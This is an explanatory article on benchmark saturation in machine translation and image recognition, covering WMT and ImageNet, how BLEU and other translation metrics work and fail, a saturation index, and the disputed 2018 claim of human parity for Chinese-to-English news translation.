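# Saturated benchmarks in machine translation and image recognition, and what they show about progress

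## What it means for a translation or image benchmark to be saturated

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare machine learning systems. A translation benchmark might contain a few hundred paragraphs of English news and a rule for grading their German translations. An image benchmark might contain 50,000 photographs and be scored by how often a system names the right object. Because every system is tested on the same inputs under the same rule, a difference in score should reflect a difference between systems, and a rise in the best score over the years should reflect progress. Both inferences weaken once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the leading systems all score about the same, close to the highest achievable score.

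Developers train these systems by running a program that adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the system's outputs match a set of examples. A system with that many parameters can memorise much of its training data, so its score on that data is a poor guide to how it will handle new inputs. Researchers therefore score the system only on inputs absent from its training data. This has become harder now that developers train on much of the public web. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that items from public benchmarks, or close variants of them, may turn up in training data.

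Modern machine translation grew out of the sequence-to-sequence model, which reads one sequence, such as a sentence, and writes another, such as its translation. The model cuts the source sentence into words or pieces of words and turns each into a list of numbers that reflects its context. It writes the translation one piece at a time, computing a probability for every piece in its vocabulary based on the source and what it has written so far, then picking one, until it produces an end marker. The output can differ from the input in length and word order, as translations usually do. Image classification is simpler because the model takes in the pixels of a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list.

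### Two running examples: WMT and ImageNet

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which began as a workshop in 2006, supplies the field's standard test sets through a yearly contest. Each year the organisers publish new source texts, teams submit translations, and the organisers score them. WMT (2026) listed 23 language pairs and gave entrants two weeks from the release of the texts to submit their translations. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that they looked for the most recent material available, to limit overlap with training data, and used only texts originally written in the source language, because translated text can distort the results. Human translators then produced a reference translation for most language pairs. The test set stays public after the contest, and developers continue to use it.

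ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. The version that most papers use sorts them into 1,000 categories, many of them narrow, such as breeds of dog. Systems train on about 1.2 million pictures and are usually tested on a separate set of 50,000, which has stayed the same since 2012. Researchers usually report accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the system's first choice matches the recorded label. Akhtar and colleagues mention ImageNet as a familiar example of a benchmark on which most new models score near the ceiling.

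### How a translation gets a score

Scoring an image classifier takes one comparison per photograph. Scoring translations is harder because, as Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) observe in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, any input has many correct translations, most of which are unknown. Researchers have tried several ways of handling this.

The oldest automatic scores measure overlap with a reference translation. BLEU counts the word sequences that the two texts share, and chrF does the same with character sequences. A good translation that uses different words loses points, which matters more as systems improve. The references have also changed. In its call for automatic metrics, WMT (2026) warned that any references would be machine output that people had post-edited, or that a program had selected and reviewed. Overlap with these references partly measures similarity to another machine's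 output.

A learned metric is a model trained to predict human ratings. Rei, Stewart and colleagues built the best-known one, *COMET* (2020), on a multilingual language model. According to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), it learns to predict the scores human raters gave in earlier evaluation campaigns from the source, the translation and the reference. A second version leaves out the reference.

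An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate a translation. The best judges now agree with human raters more closely than the older metrics do. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces WMT26 figures in which Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.830 on a combined measure of agreement with human scores, against 0.746 for chrF and 0.736 for the 2022 version of COMET. But the choice of model matters, since a judge running on the older Llama 3.3 70B reached only 0.697. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic concern that a judge may overlook an error for the same reason that a similar model made it.

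Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a human rating protocol in which professional translators mark each error and give it a category, such as accuracy or terminology, and a severity. Under the weights that Freitag and colleagues proposed, a minor error adds 1 point to the score, a major error 5, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse 25, so zero is a perfect score. They chose the weight for major errors by trying values from 1 to 10 and looking for system rankings that were stable and distinguished the systems from one another.

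Error Span Annotation (ESA) is cheaper than MQM. Raters highlight minor and major errors without classifying them, then score the passage from 0 to 100 with their own highlights in view. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested it on English-to-German systems in *Error Span Annotation*. ESA and a fresh round of MQM each ordered 94.9% of system pairs the same way as WMT's original MQM ratings.

### Why translation has no natural 100%

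On ImageNet, 100% means that the system matched every recorded label. Some of those labels are wrong, so the practical ceiling is lower, but the scale has a fixed top. Translation scales lack a fixed top in this sense, because a text's score can depend on how raters see it. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to rate English-to-Japanese output on a 0 to 100 scale with written descriptions for each band, where 85 and above meant complete transfer of meaning and perfectly natural language. The same professional human translation averaged 75.5 when raters saw one translation per screen and 81.2 when they saw two side by side.

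Raters also differ a great deal. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues had their own professionals repeat the MQM annotation on translations that WMT's annotators had already marked. The professionals found 0.53 errors per segment, while the earlier group had found 3.37. In an experiment described in *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of almost 16 points. Automatic scores don't have this variation, but their scales are arbitrary. According to Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, one widely used version of COMET gives most translations scores between 60% and 80%.

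The ceiling of a translation benchmark, meaning the highest score attainable in practice, has to be estimated, and the estimate depends on the metric, the raters and even the screen layout. A score of 85 therefore does not necessarily leave 15 points to gain.

### Saturation, stagnation, parity and mastery

Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 text benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated. They call a benchmark saturated only when the top systems' scores are too close to separate statistically and are approaching the ceiling. If the top scores are bunched well below the ceiling, such as five systems between 40% and 42%, the benchmark has stagnated. The systems may share a weakness that a new training method will remove, or the scoring may be too noisy to detect the differences between them. In either case, the benchmark could become useful again.

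Human parity is the claim that raters find no significant difference between machine and human output on a given test. It can occur without saturation, and vice versa, because saturation depends on how much machines differ from each other rather than from people. In the English-to-Japanese ratings just described, four systems scored above the human translation when raters saw one text at a time, but the benchmark still clearly separated the systems, with averages ranging from 58.0 to 80.4.

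Parity also depends on who rates the translations. For Chinese-to-English news at WMT 2020, crowd workers ranked a professional human translation last of the nine entries they rated. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the same texts, the human translation ranked above all eight machine systems.

Mastery is a stronger claim than any of these. It means that systems can reliably do the task the benchmark stands for, on the inputs people bring to it. Akhtar and colleagues treat saturation as neutral on whether systems have reached mastery. A tie near the ceiling may reflect mastery if the test is valid and covers the task well, but if the test is too small or too shallow, the tie shows only that the test can no longer detect the remaining differences between systems.

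### Putting a number on it

To make the definition usable, Akhtar and colleagues turn it into an index between 0 and 1. They take the five best scores on a benchmark, written as fractions, and compare the gap between the first and the fifth with the noise to expect from a finite test. The noise in a single score s is its standard error, roughly how far the score would wander if someone drew a new test of the same size from the same source:

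SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), where n_eff = n^0.5

Here n is the number of test items. The textbook formula divides by n itself; Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root, for reasons that come up below. The remaining steps combine the noise in the two scores, express the gap in units of that noise (they call this the normalised range, R), and convert the result into the index S:

SE_gap = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

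R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap

S = exp(−R²)

When the gap is much smaller than the noise, R is near 0 and S is near 1. The paper sorts S into five bands: very low (under 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high (above 0.9). A benchmark counts as saturated when S is 0.7 or more, which requires the top five to be within about 0.6 standard errors of one another.

Suppose the best system scores 0.92 and the fifth-best scores 0.90 on a test of 1,000 items. The two variance terms are 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736 and 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, for a total of 0.1636. Dividing this by 31.6, the square root of 1,000, and then taking the square root of the result gives a standard error of 0.072 for the gap. The gap of 0.02 is therefore 0.28 standard errors, which gives an S of 0.93. The table compares this example with two variations.

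| Best and fifth score | Effective number of items | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 and 0.90 | 31.6 | 0.072 | 0.28 | 0.93 | very high |
| 0.92 and 0.90 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 1.56 | 0.09 | low |
| 0.42 and 0.40 | 31.6 | 0.124 | 0.16 | 0.97 | very high |

The first two rows describe the same five systems on the same test and differ only in how they treat n, yet this moves the benchmark from the top band to the second lowest. Akhtar and colleagues defend the square root on practical grounds, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest ones would look unsaturated almost regardless of the scores. But the square root has a serious drawback. On a test of ImageNet's size, 50,000 pictures, a two-point gap is about 11 ordinary standard errors, far too large to be chance, yet S is still 0.58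 with the square root.

The band names can also mislead in the other direction. In the second row, the 95% margin for the gap is 1.96 × 0.0128, or 0.025. The observed gap of 0.02 is smaller, so the five systems are statistically indistinguishable by the paper's own test, even though their index falls in the "low" saturation band.

The index is more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for judging any single one. When Akhtar and colleagues recomputed it with the full n, the order of the 60 benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band, and most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. The formula also treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples, although all systems answer the same items. A paired, item-by-item comparison can often detect smaller differences.

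The table's last row shows another limit of the index. Systems at 42% and 40% get a higher index than systems at 92% and 90%, because noise is greatest for scores near one half. S treats the best score observed so far as the ceiling, so it does not measure how far the leaders are from a perfect score. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can therefore be high even when performance is low. The index detects a tie at the top, but deciding whether that tie is saturation or stagnation takes outside evidence, such as a count of wrong labels, a human score on the same items, or a later system that scores clearly higher.

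### Four readings of a saturated score

Even if that evidence shows that the leading systems are tied near the ceiling, the result has four possible interpretations, and more than one may be true of the same benchmark.

Systems may have mastered the task. If so, they should do nearly as well on new test items and in actual use.

A benchmark can also be saturated because its metric no longer registers differences in quality between translations. To check for this, one can score the same outputs with a finer method and see whether the systems still tie. *Hy-MT3* reports this kind of problem with learned metrics and single overall scores, which make it hard to separate strong models or see where they fail.

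The problem may instead be the test items. If they are too easy, even mediocre systems get them right, and the benchmark doesn't test the hard part of the task. If some are mislabeled, the last few points measure how well a system matches the errors. New or corrected items should then widen the gaps between the leading systems' scores or lower them all.

Finally, developers may have tuned their systems to the test, on purpose or through years of choosing whatever raised the score. Kocmi and colleagues noted that some teams at WMT25 had used one of the LLM judges in the official automatic ranking as a reward signal for their own systems. In the same contest, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably below the best systems.

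## English to German and French, 2014 onwards: progress counted in BLEU

As neural networks became the standard method of machine translation, researchers compared them mostly on two test sets from the 2014 WMT contest, English to German and English to French. The French set has 3,003 news sentences. The organisers also supplied training data, about 36 million sentence pairs for French and 4.5 million for German, so research groups could train on similar data, translate the same sentences and report a single BLEU score. The German set became so standard that *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), a suite for timing AI hardware, used BLEU on it to measure translation quality.

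### How BLEU works

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002. It starts from n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The counts are clipped, meaning that an n-gram earns credit no more often than it appears in the reference. Without clipping, an output consisting of the word "the" repeated ten times could have perfect single-word precision. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

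BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a system could raise its precision by writing only the few words most likely to match the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference translation of a German sentence is "the company will not close the plant in Leipzig this year". Output A is "the company will now close the plant in Leipzig this year", which differs from the reference by one letter and reverses the meaning. Output B is "this year the company will not shut its Leipzig plant", which is correct.

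| | A: near-copy with a serious error | B: correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Two-word runs | 8 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Three-word runs | 6 of 9 | 2 of 8 |
| Four-word runs | 4 of 8 | 1 of 7 |
| Geometric mean | 0.702 | 0.336 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.905 |
| BLEU | 70.2 | 30.4 |

The wrong translation scores more than twice as high. B scores above zero only because it happens to share the four-word run "the company will not" with the reference. "This year the Leipzig plant will stay open" shares no four-word run, so its four-word precision is zero, which makes its whole score zero. In practice BLEU pools the counts over the whole test set before dividing, which evens out many of these chance differences. Pooling doesn't help when a system consistently words things differently from the reference translator.

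### The scores from 2014 to 2018

The leading systems in 2014 were phrase-based, meaning that they assembled translations from fragments found paired in human-translated text. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) instead used two neural networks, one that compressed the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and another that wrote the translation from it. Five such models working together scored 34.81 BLEU on English to French, against 33.30 for a phrase-based baseline, though the best system from the 2014 contest scored higher, at 37.0. Feeding in the source sentence backwards raised a single model's score from 26.17 to 30.59.

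*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) removed the fixed-length bottleneck. Its model reweighted the source words for each word it wrote, a mechanism now called attention. The model scored only 28.45 BLEU on the full French test set, but much of the deficit came from words outside its 30,000-word vocabulary. On sentences without unknown words it scored 36.15, slightly above the 35.63 of the phrase-based system Moses.

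| System | Year | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based systems | 2014 | 20.7 | 37.0 |
| Sutskever and colleagues, five models | 2014 | – | 34.8 |
| Bahdanau and colleagues, one model | 2014 | – | 28.5 |
| Luong and colleagues, eight models | 2015 | 23.0 | – |
| Google, eight models | 2016 | 26.3 | 41.2 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 28.4 | 41.8 |
| Large-scale back-translation | 2018 | 35.0 | 45.6 |

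Luong and colleagues set a record BLEU score of 23.0 for German with attention models in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015). Wu and colleagues passed it with deeper networks and a vocabulary of word pieces in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer, which relies on attention alone, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It added about 2 points in German and well under 1 in French. The paper gives the French score as 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another. The Transformer's main advantage, which BLEU doesn't measure, was that training it for German took about an eighth of the computation of Google's eight-model system, by the paper's estimates.

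After that the gains became small. One refinement of the Transformer scored 28.9 in German and 41.4 in French, and another scored 29.2 and 41.5. Edunov and colleagues made a larger gain in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) by adding training data. They trained a German-to-English model, used it to translate 226 million sentences of German news, and paired the machine-made English with the original German as extra training examples. That raised the German score to 35.0, above the 33.3 of the commercial translator DeepL. In French, DeepL scored slightly higher, at 45.9 to 45.6.

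No later advance on these test sets was as large. The top German-to-English score on the archived Papers With Code 2 leaderboard is 35.15, from June 2022, followed by 34.94 and 34.86.

Differences that small are hard to interpret, because BLEU scores can shift by more depending on how the scoring script splits text into words and treats capitals and punctuation. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between common configurations, and released a standard tool, sacreBLEU, to remove them. Under sacreBLEU, the 2018 records drop from 35.0 to 33.8 for German and from 45.6 to 43.8 for French. The French drop is nearly three times the Transformer's margin over Google's system.

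### What the 2018 jump was made of

Some sentences in the German test set began as English news, which human translators put into German. The others began as German news, so their English "source" is a human translation and the system's task is to recover the German original. In *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019) compared a model trained only on human translations with one that also used back-translation, testing both on 500 sentences of each kind. They also asked professional translators to rate the outputs, and standardised the ratings so that zero is roughly an average translation.

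| Original language of the sentence | BLEU without back-translation | BLEU with it | Human rating without | Human rating with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33.7 | 32.3 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| German | 31.3 | 38.9 | −0.01 | 0.10 |

Back-translation raised BLEU only on sentences originally written in German. The score fell on sentences originally written in English, which are what someone translating from English has to work with. Yet the translators preferred the back-translation model on both kinds, by similar amounts. BLEU therefore overstated the improvement on the German originals and did not show it on the English ones.

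The reason is probably the style of the references. Translated German tends to keep the word order and phrasing of the English source, a style researchers call translationese. A model trained on millions of sentences of German journalism writes more natural German, which brings it closer to the reference when the reference is German journalism, but not when it is a translation. Edunov and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that back-translation helps mainly with the simpler language of translated input. They had people translate the English originals into German and back, then fed the result to both models. Both models gained about equally, which is evidence against the rival explanation.

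BLEU rankings and human rankings also differed in the WMT contests. The back-translation system ranked sixth by BLEU in 2018 but first with human raters, and in 2019 a system of the same type ranked eighth by BLEU and first with human raters. That year WMT restricted its news test sets to text originally written in the source language.

### What a small difference in BLEU is worth

When translations are poor, most mismatched n-grams come from mistakes, so BLEU mainly reflects errors. As systems improve, a growing share of the mismatches comes from legitimate differences in wording. BLEU should therefore become less informative among the best systems, and the WMT organisers reported something like this in 2019. For 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation between automatic and human scores fell as they narrowed the comparison to the best systems, sometimes to zero or below.

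Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined those data by sliding a window of fixed size from the worst systems to the best, instead of shrinking the group. With only four systems in the window, the correlation varied widely at every level of quality, with no consistent trend towards the top. The English-to-Kazakh results showed the decline even though the best systems were far from human quality, while the correlation rose for English to Chinese, where the best systems were close to it. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the correlation depends on how close the compared systems are to each other. That is still a problem for a mature benchmark, because its leading systems are usually close.

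They also showed that very bad systems had inflated BLEU's apparent accuracy. Almost any metric will give a terrible translation system a low score, and one such outlier can produce a high correlation by itself. For English to German in 2019, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 0.97 across 22 systems and 0.81 after they removed two outliers. For English to Kazakh, it fell from 0.85 to 0.58. One metric that worked without a reference translation fell from 0.92 to −0.01 for English to German, so its apparent accuracy had come entirely from the outliers.

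Researchers mostly use BLEU to decide which of two systems is better, so Mathur and colleagues also checked 1,362 pairs of systems against human judgements. When the BLEU difference was statistically significant but no more than 3 points, human raters found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Most papers were reporting gains of 1 or 2 points. For differences of 3 to 5 points, raters found no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs. When the BLEU difference was not significant, raters found a significant one about half the time. The character-based score chrF and two metrics built on neural language models made fewer errors, but more than half of each metric's errors were common to all five metrics compared.

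The human scores were all WMT's own ratings from 0 to 100, and the raters may have missed real differences where they found none. A change of raters can also reverse a ranking, as happened with the 2020 Chinese-to-English ratings in the previous section.

### Better references, same formula

The reference translations are part of the problem. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) asked linguists to paraphrase the official reference for the 2019 English-to-German test set (1,997 sentences) as much as possible without altering its meaning. They then rescored the contest entries against the paraphrases, using the same BLEU formula. The table lists four of the top seven entries, ordered by human rating.

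| System | Human rating | BLEU, official reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.347 | 43.6 | 15.1 |
| Microsoft, best-rated entry | 0.311 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| MSRA | 0.214 | 46.0 | 14.2 |
| MLLP | 0.189 | 42.4 | 13.3 |

The system that raters liked best scores 2.4 BLEU points below MSRA against the official reference. Scores against the paraphrase are much lower, but they put all seven systems in the same order as the human ranking, apart from ties. Using the paraphrase raised the rank correlation with human scores, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, from 0.72 to 0.79 across all 22 entries and from 0.75 to 0.91 on the 2018 test set.

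The matched n-grams suggest why. With the official reference, the winning system's most frequent matching 4-gram was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which matched 28 times. A system can easily get such matches by following the structure of the source. With the paraphrase, the most frequent matches were content, such as the name of a town or the strength of an earthquake. Raters judged the paraphrase slightly less accurate than the official reference (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100), so a more accurate reference is not necessarily better for scoring. Using several references at once did not help more than using a single paraphrase.

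The paraphrase has a weakness too, because scoring against it puts the three best-rated systems within 0.2 points of each other, too close to rank reliably. Still, the experiment shows that BLEU failed on the best systems partly because it favoured one style of translation, and that this bias penalised techniques that made output more natural. Freitag and colleagues suggest that researchers may already have discarded good methods because of it.

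### How papers used the numbers

This mattered because researchers treated BLEU as more than a rough guide. For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), Marie, Fujita and Rubino read 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2010 to 2020 and recorded how each one compared systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers and was the only evidence of quality in 74.3% of them, and in 82.1% of those from 2019 and 2020. Over the decade, researchers proposed at least 108 metrics they claimed were better, but 89% of these never appeared in another paper in the sample.

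The share of papers that used a significance test to check whether a difference in scores could be due to chance peaked at 65% in 2011 and dropped sharply after 2016. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their scores with figures copied from earlier work, which rules out such a test because the earlier outputs are missing. In the same two years, 17.4% of papers had all the problems that Marie and colleagues looked for: they relied only on BLEU, copied scores, used neither the standard scoring tool nor a significance test, and compared systems built on different data.

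Marie and colleagues rescored entries from the 2020 contest to show what can go wrong. One Japanese-to-English system led another by 1.1 BLEU, which most papers would treat as a clear win, and the difference was statistically significant. But the two were statistically tied on chrF, and human raters ranked the system with the lower BLEU score first. In another test, they replaced one sentence of a system's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times, and BLEU for the whole output fell from 25.5 to 18.7.

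### The case for BLEU

BLEU survived so long because it is useful. It takes almost no effort to compute once a reference translation exists, and anyone with the same outputs and settings gets the same number. Developers make far too many decisions about data and model design to put each one to human raters. Marie and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept BLEU as a valid metric when researchers use it properly. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a thesis, adds that nearly universal use of BLEU left a valuable historical record, and that the score identifies poor translations well and reliably detects substantial improvements.

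In Google's 2016 evaluation, raters scored 500 French translations on a scale from 0 to 6. The phrase-based system, with a BLEU of 37.0, averaged 3.87, and the neural system, with 40.35, averaged 4.46. Wu and colleagues then trained the neural system further to increase BLEU itself. BLEU rose by another 0.81 points, but the average human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44. They left this step out of their experiments on Google's production data.

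The claim about large gains holds best for comparisons between systems of the same kind. In the contests of 2006 to 2012, BLEU often agreed poorly with human judgement. Mathur and colleagues think the cause may have been systems built on hand-written rules, which produced acceptable translations in unusual wording. The neural systems of 2014 to 2017 were similar enough that this problem mattered less, until back-translation changed the style of the output.

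### What had levelled off

By the early 2020s the top scores on the reverse-direction leaderboard were within 0.3 points of each other. This suggests saturation, but it's unclear how near they were to a ceiling, since a perfect translation can score far below 100. A BLEU score is also only loosely tied to the system behind it. In 2014, Sutskever and colleagues calculated that using the reference translation to choose the best of 1,000 candidates per sentence from the old phrase-based baseline would give a French score of about 45, close to the neural record four years later.

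The slowdown is therefore mainly evidence of BLEU's limits. BLEU could detect the improvement from phrase-based to neural translation, but by 2018 it was missing improvements that professional translators noticed on the same test set. The German set's mixture of original and translated text made the problem worse.

Human ratings are more informative about the systems than BLEU scores are. Google's raters gave the human French translations 4.82, so its neural system had closed about 60% of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translation. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott and colleagues showed three professional translators a machine translation and the human reference without revealing which was which. In French the two came out roughly equal, but in German the translators preferred the human version 80% of the time. Translation into German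 therefore still had clear room for improvement in 2018, the year other researchers claimed human parity for Chinese to English.

Researchers now compare leading systems mainly on WMT's yearly test sets, using human error annotation, learned metrics and LLM judges, rather than by BLEU on the 2014 sets. However, developers can tune their systems to learned metrics as well as to BLEU.

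## The 2018 claim of human parity in Chinese to English news translation

In March 2018 a team at Microsoft reported that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues based this claim on human ratings rather than BLEU, which they considered nearly useless for judging translations of near-human quality. They released their translations and ratings so that others could check the result. By August two other groups had done so. Both changed the evaluation and found that professional translators preferred the human version.

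### The system and its ratings

The test set, newstest2017, contains 2,001 sentences from the 2017 WMT contest. Hassan and colleagues started from a Transformer that scored 24.2 BLEU on it, and back-translation raised the score to 25.57. They then trained Chinese-to-English and English-to-Chinese models together, rewarding translations from which the opposite model could reconstruct the original sentence. They also had the model write a draft and then revise it with the whole draft in view. Their best-rated system, Combo-6, took eight candidate translations from each of nine such models and picked the most promising. It scored 28.42, two points above Sogou, the best system of the 2017 contest.

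Fifteen bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time, without the rest of its article, alongside one English translation. They used a slider to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Hassan and colleagues excluded workers who failed to notice deliberately damaged translations, and standardised each worker's scores so that 0 was that worker's average and 1 was one standard deviation above it. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of the machine and human translations.

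| Translation | Average score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| Combo-6 | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| New human translation, commissioned by Microsoft | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| Sogou | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| WMT's original human reference | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| Microsoft's public translator | 56.0 | −0.398 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 | −0.468 |

Combo-6 and the new human translation did not differ significantly in score, and both scored significantly higher than everything ranked below them. The benchmark still easily separated Microsoft's research system from Sogou and the commercial translators, so it was not saturated.

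These figures combine three rounds of rating on one sample of sentences. Hassan and colleagues also ran one round on each of three other samples. The new human translation had the highest standardised score in five of the six rounds, but never by a significant margin over Combo-6.

The conclusion that the system was as good as a professional translator depends on assuming that the raters could see the errors, that the human translation was good professional work, that the test sentences were representative of Chinese news, and that the lack of a significant difference is evidence of equality.

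### Could the raters see the errors?

Crowd workers who see isolated sentences can't notice that a name changes from one sentence to the next. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested whether this mattered. They hired professional translators with an average of almost 14 years' experience and showed them Combo-6's translation next to Microsoft's new human translation, without saying which was which. Four translators saw the Chinese source and chose the version that better conveyed its meaning. Four others saw only the English and chose the version in better English. Each translator judged single sentences and whole articles, all from news originally written in Chinese.

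| Question and unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 103 | 19 | 86 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 74 | 22 | 104 |
| English, single sentences | 66 | 36 | 106 |
| English, whole articles | 44 | 57 | 99 |

The translators showed no significant preference when they judged the meaning of single sentences, which matches Microsoft's result. In the other three conditions, they significantly preferred the human translation. In one article about an app, the human translation used the name "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A reader who saw only one sentence might accept the name in it, but a reader of the whole article could see that the names were inconsistent.

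One weakness of the comparison between sentences and articles is that the sentence ratings for meaning come from only two translators, while the article ratings come from four. Läubli and colleagues discarded the other two translators' sentence ratings because the sentences overlapped with articles they had rated. But the two translators who supplied both kinds of rating showed the same shift. Excluding ties, they preferred the human version in 46% of sentences and 58% of articles, although the second figure is based on just 85 ratings.

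The raters' expertise also made a difference. In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers rank the human translation, Combo-6 and Google Translate side by side, with the neighbouring source sentences in view. They turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, which infers ratings from pairwise results. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 2.25 and Combo-6 1.20 based on the professionals' rankings, a significant difference. Based on the researchers' rankings, the scores were 1.32 and 0.94, which was not a significant difference. The professionals also agreed with each other more often, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Both values are low, and five raters are too few to say much about translators in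 general.

The two groups of critics later combined their work in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). One of them, a bilingual speaker, marked errors in 150 sentences without knowing who had translated them. Combo-6 had at least one incorrect word in 85 sentences, compared with 51 for the human translation. It had word-order errors in 17 sentences, compared with 1 for the human translation.

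Hassan and colleagues had examined 500 of Combo-6's sentences and found incorrect words in 7.6% of them, compared with 57% in this later count. The samples differed, but a gap this large suggests that the annotators applied very different standards. A machine's error count therefore means little unless the same person has also marked a human translation, and Microsoft's analysis did not include one.

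### How good was the human translation?

If Hassan and colleagues had used WMT's original reference as the human translation, Combo-6 would have appeared clearly better than a human, leading by about 7 points. They knew that this reference contained errors, so they ordered a new translation and told the translators not to use online translation tools. The new translation made the test harder for their own system.

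Toral and colleagues still found mistakes in the new translation, such as "Take a look of" and "Los Angles". They suspected that these came from an inexperienced translator or poorly corrected machine output. However, their examples come from texts originally written in English, for which the translator was working from an awkward Chinese version.

For the 2020 follow-up, Läubli and colleagues ordered another translation from a different agency, which had a native English speaker revise it. When professional translators judged whole articles for meaning, they preferred this version to Combo-6 by 50% to 41%, which was not a significant difference. They had preferred Microsoft's human translation to Combo-6 by a significant margin, 52% to 37%. But for the quality of the English, they chose the second agency's version over Combo-6 by 61% to 18%. The revision had apparently improved the style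 but lost some of the content. Words that carried meaning were missing from 62 of the 150 sentences, compared with 34 for Combo-6 and 22 for Microsoft's human translation.

Whether the same machine output reached parity on meaning could therefore depend on which agency's translation it was compared with. Both agencies employed professionals, so a result against a single reference is weak evidence about professional translators in general.

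### Half of the Chinese began as English

Like the 2014 German test set, newstest2017 mixed original and translated text. WMT's organisers collected about 1,000 sentences each of Chinese and English news, then had each set translated into the other language. Half of the Chinese text that Microsoft's system translated was therefore itself a translation from English.

Translated text tends to be simpler and more conventional than original writing, which should make it easier for a machine to translate. Toral and colleagues checked this with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. In samples of equal length, the ratio was 13% higher for the original Chinese than for the translated text, so the original's vocabulary was more varied.

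The text's original language also affected the rankings. On 299 sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Combo-6 scored 1.20, a significant difference. On 204 sentences first written in English, Combo-6 scored higher, 1.06 to 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

Toral and colleagues then reanalysed Microsoft's ratings. On original Chinese, the crowd workers had scored the human translation about 5 points out of 100 higher than Combo-6. On translated Chinese the gap disappeared, because Combo-6 scored over 6 points higher than it had on original Chinese, while the human translation's score barely changed. The human lead on original Chinese fell just short of significance in a model of all the ratings (p = 0.06), but was significant in a model of those sentences alone.

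Even the original crowd workers, who looked at isolated sentences, had favoured the human translation when the news was originally written in Chinese. The overall result hid this preference because the other half of the test set had been translated into Chinese. This is the most damaging evidence against the parity claim, because it doesn't depend on new raters or a new procedure.

### No significant difference is not equality

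Taken alone, Microsoft's definition makes parity easier to reach with fewer ratings. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. If the data would not be surprising, there may be no difference, or the study may be too small to detect it. Suppose that raters prefer the human translation 13 times out of 20. The p-value is 0.26, so the machine has reached parity under Microsoft's definition. If they prefer it 130 times out of 200, the same 65%, the p-value is far below 0.001 and the machine has not reached parity.

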